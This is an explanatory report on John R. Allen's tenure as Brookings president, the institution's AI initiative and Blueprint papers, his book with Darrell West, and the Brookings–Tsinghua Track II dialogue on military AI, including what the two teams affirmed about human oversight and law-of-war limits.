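# John R. Allen, Brookings' work on AI, and the US–China Track II dialogue on AI

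## Who is John R. Allen, and how did he build up AI work at Brookings?

John R. Allen is a retired four-star US Marine Corps general. He was president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, from November 2017 to June 2022. As president, he made artificial intelligence a priority for the whole institution and wrote about AI policy with his colleague Darrell West. He also helped lead unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on the military uses of AI.

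Brookings dates from 1916. Its scholars study public policy and try to bring their findings to policymakers. They work in five research programs: Economic Studies, Foreign Policy, Global Economy and Development, Governance Studies, and Metropolitan Policy. Individuals, foundations, companies and governments fund the work.

The talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which began in October 2019, are a Track II dialogue. Experts and former officials meet unofficially, and nothing they agree on commits a government. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Although Allen had commanded armies and represented a president, he took part as the head of Brookings, a private institution.

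### Career before the presidency

Allen graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1976 with a degree in operations analysis. In his first post as a general, he directed Asian and Pacific affairs in the office of the Secretary of Defense for nearly three years. He then served in Iraq's Anbar Province and spent three years as deputy commander of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. From July 2011 to February 2013 he commanded the NATO force and the American troops in Afghanistan.

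Allen retired from the Marines in 2013 and joined Brookings that June as a distinguished fellow. In September 2014 President Obama brought him back into government as special envoy to the coalition against the Islamic State, a post he held for a little over a year. Brookings named him its seventh president in October 2017, and he took over from Strobe Talbott the next month.

Allen's military background shows in his term "hyperwar", which means war in which AI speeds up decisions. Faster machines leave a commander less time to judge their recommendations.

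### The priorities of 2018 and the AIET Initiative

AI was not among the themes that Brookings' leaders put forward when Allen arrived, and neither the president nor the board's co-chairs mentioned it in their letters in Brookings' *2017 Annual Report* (2017). Talbott, in his last letter as president, wrote that the institution was giving priority to understanding the voter revolts in both major parties in 2016 and announced a new initiative on race. The co-chairs wrote about a fractious world, inequality and the state of the planet.

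In its 2018 annual report, Brookings set out three institution-wide priorities that Allen had chosen: the future of the middle class, AI and emerging technology, and American leadership in the 21st century. According to Brookings' *2019 Annual Report* (2019), he chose them because the problems were broad enough to need scholars from several programs.

Brookings' *2020 Annual Report* (2020) describes the priority label as a way to raise a subject's profile and find money for more research and publicity. The priorities "broadly influence program research agendas", Brookings wrote, but "do not dictate them". Allen's office supported the priorities by raising flexible money for a President's Special Initiatives Fund, which he could use without waiting for a donor to sponsor a particular project.

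The first large product was the Blueprint series, a set of papers by scholars from across the institution that began in September 2018. The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, or AIET Initiative, followed as the standing body to coordinate this work. Brookings gave no exact founding date when it announced the launch in its 2019 report, but the initiative existed by the autumn of that year, and most of its program still lay ahead. Brookings planned three "workstreams", each with a scholar in charge:

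| Workstream | Leader | Output by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance | Darrell West, head of Governance Studies | Papers on regulation, privacy, transparency rules and public opinion; a roundtable with Lynne Parker of the White House science office |
| AI and Bias | Nicol Turner Lee, of the Center for Technology Innovation | Papers on hiring algorithms, fairness and police use of facial recognition; briefings at the Department of Homeland Security |
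| AI and National Security | Chris Meserole, of Foreign Policy | An edited book on technological rivalry; a series of papers on Chinese AI |

The initiative also included a project on democracies and emerging technology, led by Alina Polyakova, a specialist on Russia and Europe. Brookings did not name an overall director in either report, but Meserole later held that position.

The national security workstream matters most for the talks with China. Brookings published the workstream's book, *The Global Race for Technological Superiority*, jointly with the Italian Institute for International Political Studies in Milan. The workstream collaborated with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on the papers on Chinese AI, whose authors came from universities and the defense community. In a document for donors, Brookings wrote that these papers "have already helped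 frame the policy conversation around AI and geopolitics", but it gave no example.

The bias workstream left clearer evidence of its work. Makada Henry-Nickie, a Brookings fellow, testified before the AI task force of the House Financial Services Committee. John Villasenor and Virginia Foggo, both of the UCLA School of Law, argued on a Brookings blog that a proposed federal housing rule could worsen discrimination by algorithm. Testimony and briefings show that officials listened, but it would be much harder to show that they changed policy.

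### Allen's share of the work

Allen chose AI as a subject, raised money for it, used his position as president to promote it, and wrote about it himself. At the end of 2018, Brookings (2018) put his and West's research on AI first in a list of ten things it had learned that year, and the two men later wrote a book, *Turning Point*, published in 2020. Heads of large institutions rarely write about their institutions' priorities themselves, and Allen's writing probably did as much as his fundraising to show scholars that the subject mattered.

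West, Turner Lee and Meserole, rather than Allen, ran the research workstreams, and their colleagues and outside authors wrote the papers. In its 2019 report, Brookings named Ryan Hass, a China specialist in the Foreign Policy program, as the leader of the dialogue with Chinese experts about the dangers of AI in security.

Brookings also did a good deal of work on AI as part of other projects. Mark Muro of the Metropolitan Policy Program published a report on how automation and AI affect workers and regions. He found that automation had already helped reduce middle-wage employment, and that new technology jobs were concentrating in a few large cities. A Ford Foundation grant supported the Foreign Policy program's study of China's growing reach, which involved more than 50 scholars and included AI among its subjects. Brookings might well have done work like this under any president.

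In his resignation letter, Allen (2022) wrote that he had been "grateful to inaugurate the institution's focus on artificial intelligence", along with data science and other emerging technologies. This is wrong if it means that Brookings had not studied such things before. Peter W. Singer, then a Brookings scholar, published a book on military robots in 2009, and West published a paper on robots and jobs in 2015. In 2017 West was also promoting a Brookings report on how cities can use digital technology for public safety.

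Most of the claim is accurate because Allen used the word "institution's." Before him, particular scholars and one center worked on technology. After 2018 the work had the president's backing, a share in a central fund and a body that reached across the programs, so he can fairly say that he inaugurated the institution's effort. The letter also calls Brookings "the leading voice and actor" in AI policy research, but he gave no evidence for this.

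### Donors and outside interests

Brookings does not disclose exactly who paid for the AIET Initiative. It publishes a list of donors grouped by the size of their gifts, without saying what each gift was for. The list for July 2018 to June 2019, the year in which the AI work took shape, includes many technology companies. Microsoft gave between $500,000 and $999,999. Google, Intel and the Chinese drone maker DJI each gave between $250,000 and $499,999. Amazon, Apple, Palantir, Twitter and Allen himself each gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Facebook and Cisco gave less. The embassy of Qatar gave $2 million or more, the top bracket.

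These companies had a direct stake in the rules that Brookings scholars were discussing. In the period the 2019 report covers, Governance Studies hosted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for a conversation with West about the challenges of facial recognition. Think tanks routinely hold such events, and it would be wrong to assume that Microsoft's donation bought the invitation. But readers of the research cannot check, because the donor list does not match donations to projects.

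The sharpest public concern was about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. In January of that year, a commentary in The Japan Times (2019) said that Brookings was under scrutiny for six-figure donations from the company, which many people regard as a security threat. The connection extended to Brookings' technology work in at least one case, since Huawei has publicized the 2017 report on public safety in cities, quoting West at length. This shows that the company found the report useful, but not that it paid for the report or influenced what West wrote. Huawei is not among the named donors for 2018–2019, though the same list includes twelve anonymous donors of six-figure sums.

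Brookings gave its fullest answer to this kind of criticism in 2016, before the Huawei dispute and Allen's presidency. That August, *The New York Times* reported that think tanks were pushing agendas important to their corporate donors and at times blurring the line between research and lobbying. Brookings (2016) called the story flawed and said it maintains strict policies to keep its research independent. It acknowledged that it sometimes falls short, and said it then tries to fix the problem. In a statement in Fortune (2016), it said more bluntly that at Brookings the line "is always clear, hard, and recognized" by scholars and donors. Because the *Times* story focused on the Metropolitan Policy Program, the reply deals with urban development and doesn't cover Huawei or AI. The reply describes general policy, but doesn't show how well Brookings followed that policy in its technology work.

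In 2019 Allen disclosed that he sat on the board of SparkCognition, an AI company, and advised Amida Technology. He was therefore recommending national policy on AI while helping to oversee a company that sold it. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that either company was involved in what he wrote.

### The resignation, and the initiative since

Brookings put Allen, its president, on leave on June 8, 2022, after news that federal investigators had seized his electronic data. He resigned four days later. The Nation reported in *The Government's Investigation Into a Brookings Ex-President Should Worry Think Tanks* that the FBI had accused him of secretly lobbying for Qatar and obstructing the investigation. The accusations centered on a trip he took to Qatar in June 2017, some months before he became president. In January 2023 the Justice Department told him that it had closed the investigation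 and would not charge him under the Foreign Agents Registration Act or any other law.

Ted Gayer, the executive vice president, became acting president, and the AIET Initiative continued. On January 30, 2025, Brookings (2025) announced Elham Tabassi as the initiative's new director. Tabassi, a specialist in measurement, had more than 25 years in the civil service and had been chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards. She also became a senior fellow in Global Economy and Development at Brookings.

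Her background fits the way the initiative now presents itself. "We cannot govern what we cannot measure," Brookings writes in its current account of the work, which complains that leaders lack standard methods to test and monitor AI systems. The initiative has five themes:

- transparency and accountability in the governance of AI
- ways to assess AI's effect on the economy and on jobs
- principles and standards for trustworthy AI that serves human development
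- cooperation across borders, so that national rules fit together
- a watch on technologies that are still emerging

National security, one of the three original workstreams, no longer has its own heading, but Brookings still covers the subject. The initiative links seven research centers, including the John L. Thornton China Center and the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology.

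Two newer projects go beyond research papers. TechPolicy bridge brings together people from technology companies, government, civil society and universities who might not otherwise meet. The AI capability hub is meant to give Brookings' scholars AI tools, data and help from technical analysts, on the theory that people who use the technology will give better advice about it. Brookings describes much of the hub's work in the future tense. Allen's 2019 initiative mostly commissioned papers and held events about AI, which didn't require its scholars to run AI systems themselves.

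## What did the Blueprint for the Future of AI and Allen's other Brookings writing argue?

Allen's main writing on AI at Brookings is a 2018 report and a 2020 book, both written with West, and a short paper of his own on education. He also introduced the Blueprint series, most of which other scholars wrote.

### The report of April 2018

West and Allen (2018), in *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, surveyed the subject for readers who knew little about it. They went through the uses of AI in finance, defense, health care, criminal justice, transport and city government, and ended with nine recommendations:

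- give researchers more access to data while protecting privacy
- spend more federal money on unclassified AI research
- teach digital skills and retrain workers
- create a federal AI advisory committee
- work with state and local officials
- regulate broad objectives instead of particular algorithms
- take complaints of bias seriously, and extend existing discrimination law to digital platforms
- keep humans in a position to oversee and control AI
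- punish malicious uses and strengthen cybersecurity

Brookings published the report on April 24, 2018, about five months before the Blueprint series began. The report is not part of the series and does not carry its label, but Allen later recommended it to readers of the series as an introduction.

West and Allen supported some of their recommendations with working examples. On data, they pointed to the National Cancer Institute, which lets certified researchers query health records without learning who the patients are. They gave less evidence for increasing research funding. They cited only one figure, $1.1 billion in unclassified federal spending, from 2016 testimony by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and stated that China and other leading nations spent far more.

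The advice to regulate objectives was the most contentious. West and Allen thought governments should decide what they want from AI and leave its inner workings alone, because rules for individual algorithms would slow innovation. They cited the European Union as a warning, and expected its new data protection law, which took effect a month after they wrote, to hold back European makers of self-driving cars. Their argument is in tension with their own call for more transparency, and a regulator who suspects a lending program of discrimination will often have to examine the program, or at least its results, in detail.

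Amazon, one of the Brookings donors with a stake in AI rules, paid for the report. Brookings says the conclusions are the authors' own, and many people with no tie to Amazon shared the report's view in 2018.

### The Blueprint series

The series, Brookings' *A Blueprint for the Future of AI*, ran from 2018 to 2019. In his introduction, which the legal research blog beSpacific quoted at length, Allen wrote that AI, robotics, gene editing and quantum computing would change work, security and politics, and that researchers should tell policymakers what was coming. His method was to have scholars take an emerging technology into the policy field they already knew, describe the new problems and suggest remedies. The series includes at least twelve papers, and they deal almost entirely with AI and automation:

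- **Education:** Elizabeth Mann Levesque on schools and the workforce; Allen on a national strategy; a paper on the algorithms that assign children to schools
- **Security:** Michael O'Hanlon on future warfare; Mara Karlin on how officials make strategy; Alina Polyakova on Russia
- **The economy:** Mark Muro on regional gaps; Joshua Meltzer on international trade; Henry-Nickie on financial consumers
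- **Government:** Elaine Kamarck on democracy; Adie Tomer on digital cities
- **Background:** Chris Meserole's explanation of machine learning

West led a separate Brookings series called *AI Governance*, which also took papers from outside authors.

Despite its title, the Blueprint contains no single plan. Its authors had different expectations of what AI would do, and their standards of evidence varied considerably.

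Levesque, an education scholar, argued in *The role of AI in education and the changing US workforce* that schools should teach problem-solving, teamwork and communication in every subject, because she expected work that needs these skills to be the hardest for machines to replace. She saw better science and mathematics teaching as only part of the answer. States could write the skills into their standards, because a 2015 federal law had given them more freedom in how they judge schools. She also wanted the federal government to support partnerships between colleges and employers, and to keep funding career centers that help displaced workers.

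Levesque's evidence is strongest on inequality. Students from richer families already score higher and finish college more often, and their schools are better placed to adapt. She cited the economists Harry Holzer and Sandy Baum, who looked at how students responded to a federal website on graduates' earnings and concluded that publishing general information does little for the less privileged. An online career tool could therefore end up helping the people who need it least. She also warned against reducing education to job training, since schools prepare citizens as well as workers.

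Muro's paper, *Countering the geographical impacts of automation*, has the most data. His group took McKinsey's estimates of how much of each occupation machines could take over and applied them to the mix of jobs in each place. Machines could do more than half of current work tasks in small cities such as Kokomo, Indiana, compared with 40 percent in San Jose, California, and 39 percent in Washington. He proposed help for threatened regions, including large federal investments in about ten promising mid-sized cities. Kelleher (2019) reported the findings for Fortune in *A.I. Could Widen Economic Disparity Between Urban and Rural Areas*.

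The weak point was that Muro used estimates for automation in general to forecast the effects of AI. When he later analyzed AI alone, the pattern reversed. Nevada, with its hotels and restaurants, had been among the states most exposed to automation but was among the least exposed to AI. In *AI and American Dynamism*, Orrell (2025) used the larger Brookings study behind the paper to show how quickly such estimates go out of date, though he blamed the speed of the technology, not the researchers. The policy response was slow too. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (June 2026) described AI's effects on workers as "barely on the policy agenda until this year" and the proposals that had suddenly appeared as "a soup, not a plan".

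#### The security papers

Polyakova's paper for the Brookings Institution describes Russia as unable to afford to compete in AI. Russia spent an estimated $12.5 million a year on AI research, compared with $7.4 billion at the US Defense Department for AI and related fields. She expected Moscow to turn instead to cheap disinformation, using tools that others had built for advertising. She put the known cost of the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election at about $4 million, including some $3 million over two years for a "troll farm" in St. Petersburg. On Facebook alone, its content reached 125 million Americans.

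She argued that AI would make such campaigns more effective through fake video, programs that play on people's emotions, and more precisely targeted messages. She correctly predicted that convincing fakes would become cheap and easy to make. But the fact that the content reached 125 million people doesn't show that anyone voted differently, so her claim of "high returns" goes further than her evidence. To deter attacks, she proposed that the United States review its defenses and tell Russia in advance what consequences an attack would bring. Deterrence depends on knowing who attacked, which she expected to become harder. In the passage that Democracy Digest reproduced, Kamarck also warned that AI could become a more dangerous weapon against democracy than social media had been.

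O'Hanlon, a defense analyst, built *The role of AI in future warfare* around an imagined Russian attack on Estonia or Latvia some time before 2040. He asked how many small robotic submarines Russia would need to close the port of Riga, and worked it out roughly:

1. The approach to the port is about 40 miles wide.
2. A modern torpedo can lock on to a ship from about 4,000 yards, so one armed vehicle per mile would allow several shots at each ship.
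3. One line across the approach therefore needs 40 vehicles.
4. Several lines, with spares for losses, need 200 to 500, at a cost of no more than several hundred million dollars.

This is a thought experiment, and O'Hanlon acknowledged that NATO could attack the vehicles or send its own swarms against them. But it is useful in showing that Russia could afford such a force even with a modest budget. Ukraine has since sunk Russian warships with cheap unmanned boats, which supports his point about cost, although human operators steer those boats and his mines would act on their own. O'Hanlon thought it implausible that arms control would stop such weapons. Inspectors would struggle to verify a ban, and the United States would want the weapons itself.

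Karlin considered the officials who decide whether to fight. In *The implications of artificial intelligence for national security strategy*, she suggested that AI could have challenged the belief, widespread in Washington in 2012, that the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad was losing his war. She had overseen a Pentagon review of policy on autonomous weapons, and she was wary of the usual assurance that humans will make the important decisions. She wrote that this was easy to say and perhaps "also lazy", because machines will already have shaped the options those humans see.

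### Allen's argument about education

Allen's own contribution, *Why we need to rethink education in the artificial intelligence age*, appeared in January 2019. He argued in five steps.

1. AI will reshape almost every field, and the winners will be the countries and companies with the best algorithms, the most talent, the most data and the most computing power.
2. Talent comes from education, which makes schooling the "pivot point" of the American future.
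3. The United States is falling behind in these technologies.
4. A country that comes second will be technologically inferior, and this could lead to "national strategic subservience".
5. The United States therefore needs a national strategy for education in the digital age.

For the first step he referred readers to the 2018 report, which contains many examples of AI in use but much less about who will win. One of its figures for China is also unreliable, because West and Allen described it in two different ways. In one place they wrote that China aimed to invest $150 billion in AI, and in another that it planned to build an AI industry worth almost $150 billion by 2030. Polyakova repeated the claim about investment in her paper.

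Allen supported the second step with a comparison to the Cold War. He wrote that America's missiles, bombers and submarines had depended on a large supply of engineers trained in American schools. The comparison is reasonable, but he gave no figures and left out immigration. Scientists trained in Europe did much of the early American work on nuclear weapons and rockets, and a country can import talent faster than it can rebuild its schools. A child who started first grade when Allen wrote won't finish college until about 2035, yet he considered the race urgent. He also didn't explain why talent should matter more than data or computing power.

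Allen asserted the third and fourth steps without supporting them. He wrote that the United States was falling behind "in both relative and absolute terms", but he offered no measurement, and later in the same paper he urged the country to "maintain our lead". Both can be true if the lead was shrinking, but that is a weaker claim than falling behind. The fourth step matters most because it makes school reform a matter of national survival. Allen called subservience "simply unimaginable" and did not describe how it would come about. Countries that are second in an important technology usually buy it, copy it or find allies who have it. Allen needed to give a reason why AI would be different, such as a military advantage so large that rivals could never catch up.

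The paper's practical proposals are more modest. The strategy would pay for digital classrooms and train teachers to work in them. Allen thought software could show at the end of each day whether a student was keeping up, so teachers could correct problems immediately. He also saw that students who were already behind might fall further back. He wanted a national program to bring the internet to every citizen. A reader can support all of these proposals without accepting the idea of a race. But Allen and Levesque differ on the purpose of schools. He wanted a system that stressed AI, big data and supercomputing, while she warned against setting goals too narrowly.

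### *Turning Point*

*Turning Point* (West and Allen, 2020), the book that followed, has chapters on health care, education, transport, online commerce and defense. It begins with definitions because West and Allen thought many fears of AI came from confusion about the word. They wrote that people lump different things together and then imagine all-knowing machines that nobody can control. A clear definition helps, but it can't settle whether people will be able to control more capable systems.

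The authors had become more willing to regulate since 2018, when they had held up Europe as a warning. At a Brookings webinar in August 2020, *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence*, Allen called the values that Americans share with the European Union "the perfect platform" for working together on regulation and standards. He also said that no algorithm came close to meeting the legal tests for using force, including distinction and proportionality. He said the United States needed to talk with China about voluntary limits on AI, as it had once negotiated arms control with states whose values it did not share. O'Hanlon had been much less hopeful about that.

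MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, picked out two of the book's proposals. The first was the AI impact statement, which West compared in the webinar to the environmental impact statement that American law has required for major federal projects for about 50 years. The AI statement would apply to AI that receives public money and affects very large numbers of people, "like millions". The organization responsible would have to consider the effects on society, identify the ethical problems and explain how it might reduce them.

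West did not say who would check the statements or what would happen if one was poor. The environmental version requires an agency to study and publish a project's consequences, but not to choose the least harmful option. It has force largely because opponents can sue over a careless study. Without a similar check, an AI impact statement could easily become a formality. Requiring statements only for publicly funded work would also leave out most commercial products.

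The other proposal was to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency that gave Congress its own technical advice from 1972 to 1995. Committees requested studies, which staff and outside experts wrote under the supervision of a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. The new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich closed the office to save money. West said Congress had lost its adviser just as the internet was developing. The case for such an office is strong, since legislators otherwise depend on the executive branch and on companies with a commercial interest. But the office could only inform them, and many disputes over AI are more about interests than facts.

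The book also recommends that companies hire ethicists, write codes of ethics, keep records that auditors can follow, and set up internal boards to examine products before release. It calls for independent auditors to test systems for bias, and for the government to reconsider the legal immunity of digital platforms and give academic researchers access to computing power through a national "cloud".

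### Hemphill's review

Thomas Hemphill reviewed the book in *Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. He called it well researched and thought legislators should consider its recommendations. His main complaint, perhaps surprising in that magazine, was that West and Allen ignored the technology industry's economic and political power and relied on companies to police themselves. He asked why the public should trust those companies to appoint the right people, and whether executives would treat an ethics board as anything more than advisory.

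Hemphill is right about the internal measures, because a company chooses its own ethicists and can overrule them. In April 2019, Google scrapped an outside council on AI ethics little more than a week after announcing it. His objection is weaker against the whole book, because West and Allen also asked for independent audits and for enforcement of the laws against discrimination and anticompetitive behavior, as Hemphill himself notes. But they did not explain how such rules would overcome opposition from the companies' lobbyists. They told the webinar audience that a Democratic president and Congress would probably produce a national privacy law, but no such law passed after the Democrats won both in 2020.

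Hemphill's second objection was about security. He cited $4.2 billion in cybercrime losses in 2020 and 36 billion records exposed in the first half of that year, and asked how safe people would be once AI systems made life-and-death decisions. These figures cover computer crime in general, so they show that AI systems will run on insecure networks, but not how much AI adds to the danger. West and Allen had recommended more spending on cybersecurity, and Hemphill did not explain why that would not be enough.

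### What became of three proposals

Members of Congress introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill to create an advisory committee on AI, in December 2017. West and Allen supported the bill in 2018, but the idea was not theirs. It lapsed without a vote. Congress later used the defense bill that took effect in January 2021 to require the Commerce Department to set up a National AI Advisory Committee. The department appointed the first members in April 2022, and they issued their first annual report in May 2023, more than two years after the law took effect. West and Allen had wanted a report within 180 days of the law, because they thought the original bill's 540 days too slow. It is unclear how active the committee has been since the administration changed in January 2025.

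**Impact statements.** By the end of 2025, Congress had not passed a general requirement for AI impact statements. Members have repeatedly introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act, first in 2019, that would make large companies assess their automated decision systems. In a March 2024 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to assess AI that could affect people's safety or rights. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 but kept assessments for "high-impact" uses and gave agencies a year to comply. This requirement resembles West and Allen's proposal but covers only the government's own use of AI, not everything that public money pays for.

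Congress had not reopened the Office of Technology Assessment by the end of 2025. House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart it in 2019, a year before the book came out, but the final spending law left the money out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had meanwhile set up a larger science and technology team, which now does some of the same work. Congress never repealed the law that established the old office, so it would only need to fund the office again to reopen it.

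## How did the US–China dialogue on military AI begin, and what had it agreed by 2020?

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue first met in Beijing on October 23, 2019. The Chinese host was Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, or CISS. Its chair, Fu Ying, had been China's vice foreign minister and its ambassador to Britain. Participants did not publicly explain how the talks began until January 2025, at the Brookings Institution webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*.

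### Three accounts of the origin

Ryan Hass, who moderated the webinar, introduced Chris Meserole as one of the key drivers behind the dialogue. Meserole said it began in "2018 or so". AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had persuaded many people that AI was advancing faster than expected, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. Meserole feared that if the two powers built up military AI without a way to communicate, they could misread each other and end up in a conflict neither wanted.

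He also said they began with only two countries because, in his reading of the history of nuclear weapons, useful norms emerged between the superpowers and then spread to everyone else. This is a fair account of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, since Washington and Moscow drafted much of the text, though Ireland had proposed the idea years earlier.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave a more exact date. In July 2019 CISS organized a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum, and afterward Brookings asked Fu whether the two sides could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. According to CISS, Fu moderated the session and Tom Stefanick, a visiting researcher at Brookings, spoke at it. Stefanick thought AI was unlikely to change most military systems in the foreseeable future, a calmer view than Meserole's. He later joined the project. The Chinese report of the session does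 not mention John Allen.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the talks, traced them to his conversation with "a very senior leader in town", whom he did not name. The foundation's *Genie in a bottle* describes him as "quietly facilitating" the talks since 2019. Caporn, in *Andrew Forrest speaks out on concerns for unconstrained AI use*, credited the foundation with helping to bring the two superpowers together. That claim is too generous, because the participants were experts and former officials, and neither Meserole nor Xiao said that Forrest had started the project.

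The three accounts are consistent if Brookings staff discussed the idea in 2018, Forrest offered support, and Brookings approached Fu the following summer. They don't establish who thought of it first. Interest among the staff was wide. *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a Blueprint series paper by Hass and Balin, also addressed talk of an arms race.

None of the three speakers named Allen. Forrest's "senior leader" could have been him, since he ran a prominent Washington institution, but the description fits many other people. The omission doesn't prove much, because Allen had resigned during an FBI investigation and the speakers may have preferred to leave him out. Still, their accounts suggest that Meserole and his colleagues did much of the early thinking, and nothing in them supports the idea that Allen conceived the dialogue himself.

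### Funders, secrecy and the first three rounds

The project's other funder, alongside Minderoo, was the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, according to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Berggruen's co-founder Nathan Gardels explained its reasons in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. He thought conflict with China was unavoidable and cooperation essential, and called the practical answer "a partnership of rivals". Nils Gilman, a Berggruen vice president, was a member of the project, and Berggruen's magazine, Noema, published its first results. Despite these ties, nothing suggests that Berggruen steered the conclusions.

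The participants agreed to keep their discussions and findings confidential, and did so until December 2020. Meserole said this took the pressure off and helped build trust, as did the dinners and side conversations at in-person meetings. As a result of the confidentiality, outsiders know only what the hosts later chose to publish.

Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American officials believe Chinese engineers ignore these failures, they may decide that adding safeguards of their own would leave them behind, and Chinese officials may reason the same way. The memos gave each team evidence that the other understood the problem. This is a sensible way to weaken one argument for rushing, although a country's military may not act on a risk just because its experts understand it.

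The second round took place on February 14, 2020, during the Munich Security Conference. Huang (2020), in *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich*, reported that Allen and Fu led the two sides. Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, headed the Chinese research team. The team included two engineers from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military electronics.

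The next day Allen commented on a public conversation between Fu and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to CISS's *China And US Should Join Hands In AI Governance* (2020), he said AI could make armies more efficient, reduce casualties and help commanders make decisions, but that keeping effective human control would be hard. He wanted ethical supervision to be part of the design and use of these systems, to protect American values.

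The third round took place online because of the pandemic. CISS (2020) dated it October 26–27 in a report published on October 30. A later CISS list gives October 31, which must be a mistake. Allen and Fu addressed the meeting. The participants generally agreed that the two countries should set up a way to manage crises involving AI, but CISS did not describe how it would work.

Allen was therefore the public head of the American side, much as Fu was of the Chinese side. By autumn 2021, CISS was calling Hass the US project lead, while Allen gave the welcoming remarks.

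### Four topics

The talks became public on December 17, 2020, when Noema published *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, a pair of essays by Fu and Allen (2020). Allen listed four topics.

The teams asked whether AI-enabled weapons systems need special limits on what they may attack, and whether some areas should be free of them. Fu later gave nuclear power plants and large dams as examples of off-limits targets in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already protects such sites in most circumstances. China has joined it but the United States has not, so a specific promise about AI would add to American commitments.

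**Proportionality and human oversight.** The concern was unintended escalation. Suppose an automated defense system shoots down a drone and recommends a strike on the base that launched it. Under the law of war, a commander must ask whether the expected harm to civilians near the base would be excessive. Fu also used proportionality to mean that force in self-defense must match the seriousness of the attack. By that test, bombing a base over one drone may be wrong even if no civilians live nearby. A computer might help estimate the number of civilians, but judging how serious an attack is requires political sense. Fu doubted that AI-enabled weapons could make such judgments and wanted human commanders to keep the initiative.

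The topic of off-limits data covered both the data that armies may use to train weapons and attacks on that data. An enemy could slip mislabeled pictures into a training set so that a weapon mistakes buses for troop carriers. Allen asked whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data. Deceiving an enemy's sensors is an old and often lawful part of war, so armies would be giving up something useful. It would also be difficult to prove who had corrupted the data. Fu also wanted armies to collect data lawfully, label it accurately and have enough of it. These aims could conflict with strict limits on what they may collect.

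The teams discussed what the two countries should do to develop international norms. Fu proposed holding official talks and exchanging and translating documents. At a public session on December 18, she also suggested an international committee inspired by Pugwash, the conferences at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons (CISS 2020).

### What the two teams affirmed

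According to Allen, both teams affirmed three points:

1. The use of AI-enabled weapons systems should comply with customary and international law, especially distinction and proportionality. Developers as well as operators should receive training and bear responsibility for this.
2. These systems should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
3. The two sides should hold more dialogues about the risks and how to respond to them.

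The first point mostly repeats what the law already requires of any weapon. The mention of developers is more interesting because the law of war puts most duties on states and commanders. Neither essay explains how a programmer would be held responsible for a strike that happened years after they finished the work.

The meaning of the second point depends largely on the word "appropriate". Pentagon policy has used the same word since 2012 for the level of human judgment it requires, and it does not require a person to approve every shot. Other accounts of the talks describe a stricter standard. CISS reported after the third round that there should always be human supervision throughout an AI system's decision-making, and Gardels wrote of ensuring that commanders are "always in the loop". Allen's version is probably the safest guide to what the Americans accepted.

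In her essay, Fu wrote that both sides agreed on the need for restraint, then went further and said that countries should prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Allen's list includes no such prohibition. Taken literally, Fu's prohibition would cover every AI decision aid, because she also wrote that AI cannot reproduce a human sense of responsibility.

The technical worries were easier to share. Both teams were concerned that:

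- systems based on machine learning fail in unexpected and poorly understood ways
- their speed could escalate a conflict before people can intervene
- the weapons could spread to groups outside any government's control
- a weapon could kill civilians by mistake or because someone had tampered with it

They wanted more testing and more research on "explainable AI", meaning systems whose reasoning people can follow. Allen concluded that American and Chinese experts agreed on the risks more than they disagreed. That is plausible of the participants, but experts who accept an invitation to such talks are likely to see a danger already.

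### Fu Ying's case against seeking a ban

Many campaigners want a treaty against weapons that find and kill people on their own. Fu thought this was the wrong goal for now because a worldwide agreement would be hard to reach, negotiations would drag on, and the military use of AI was "all but inevitable". She preferred requiring the weapons to comply with existing law.

The slow pace of diplomacy supports Fu. The United Nations began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, and five years of talks had produced 11 principles, according to CSIS's *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, a Chinese analysis published in translation. The United States and China, whose armies Fu was writing about, both stayed out of the 1997 treaty against landmines, though supporters of a ban can reply that the treaty succeeded without the largest powers and changed the behavior of many armies.

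Her claim that military use of AI is inevitable is weaker. Armies will certainly use AI in some form, but that doesn't mean they will use every kind of AI weapon. Her alternative may also be closer to a ban than it looks. She doubted that current AI could reliably tell civilians from soldiers or limit the damage of a strike. If she was right, a strict reading of existing law would already rule out many autonomous weapons, at least until they improved. Unlike a ban, though, her approach would probably leave each government to judge its own weapons.

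The Chinese team also proposed grading weapons by their degree of autonomy. Fu offered five possible levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Engineers grade self-driving cars on a similar scale. The levels were meant to let negotiators specify the human role at each one, for instance by requiring a person to approve each target when a weapon is above a certain level.

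Fu did not define the levels, and it isn't obvious how "semi-automated" differs from "partially automated". A single grade also doesn't show which of a weapon's functions are automated. A missile may steer itself while a person chooses the target, and a software update could let the same missile choose the target without changing its appearance. A grading system would need to cover each function separately, and inspectors would need some way to check the software.

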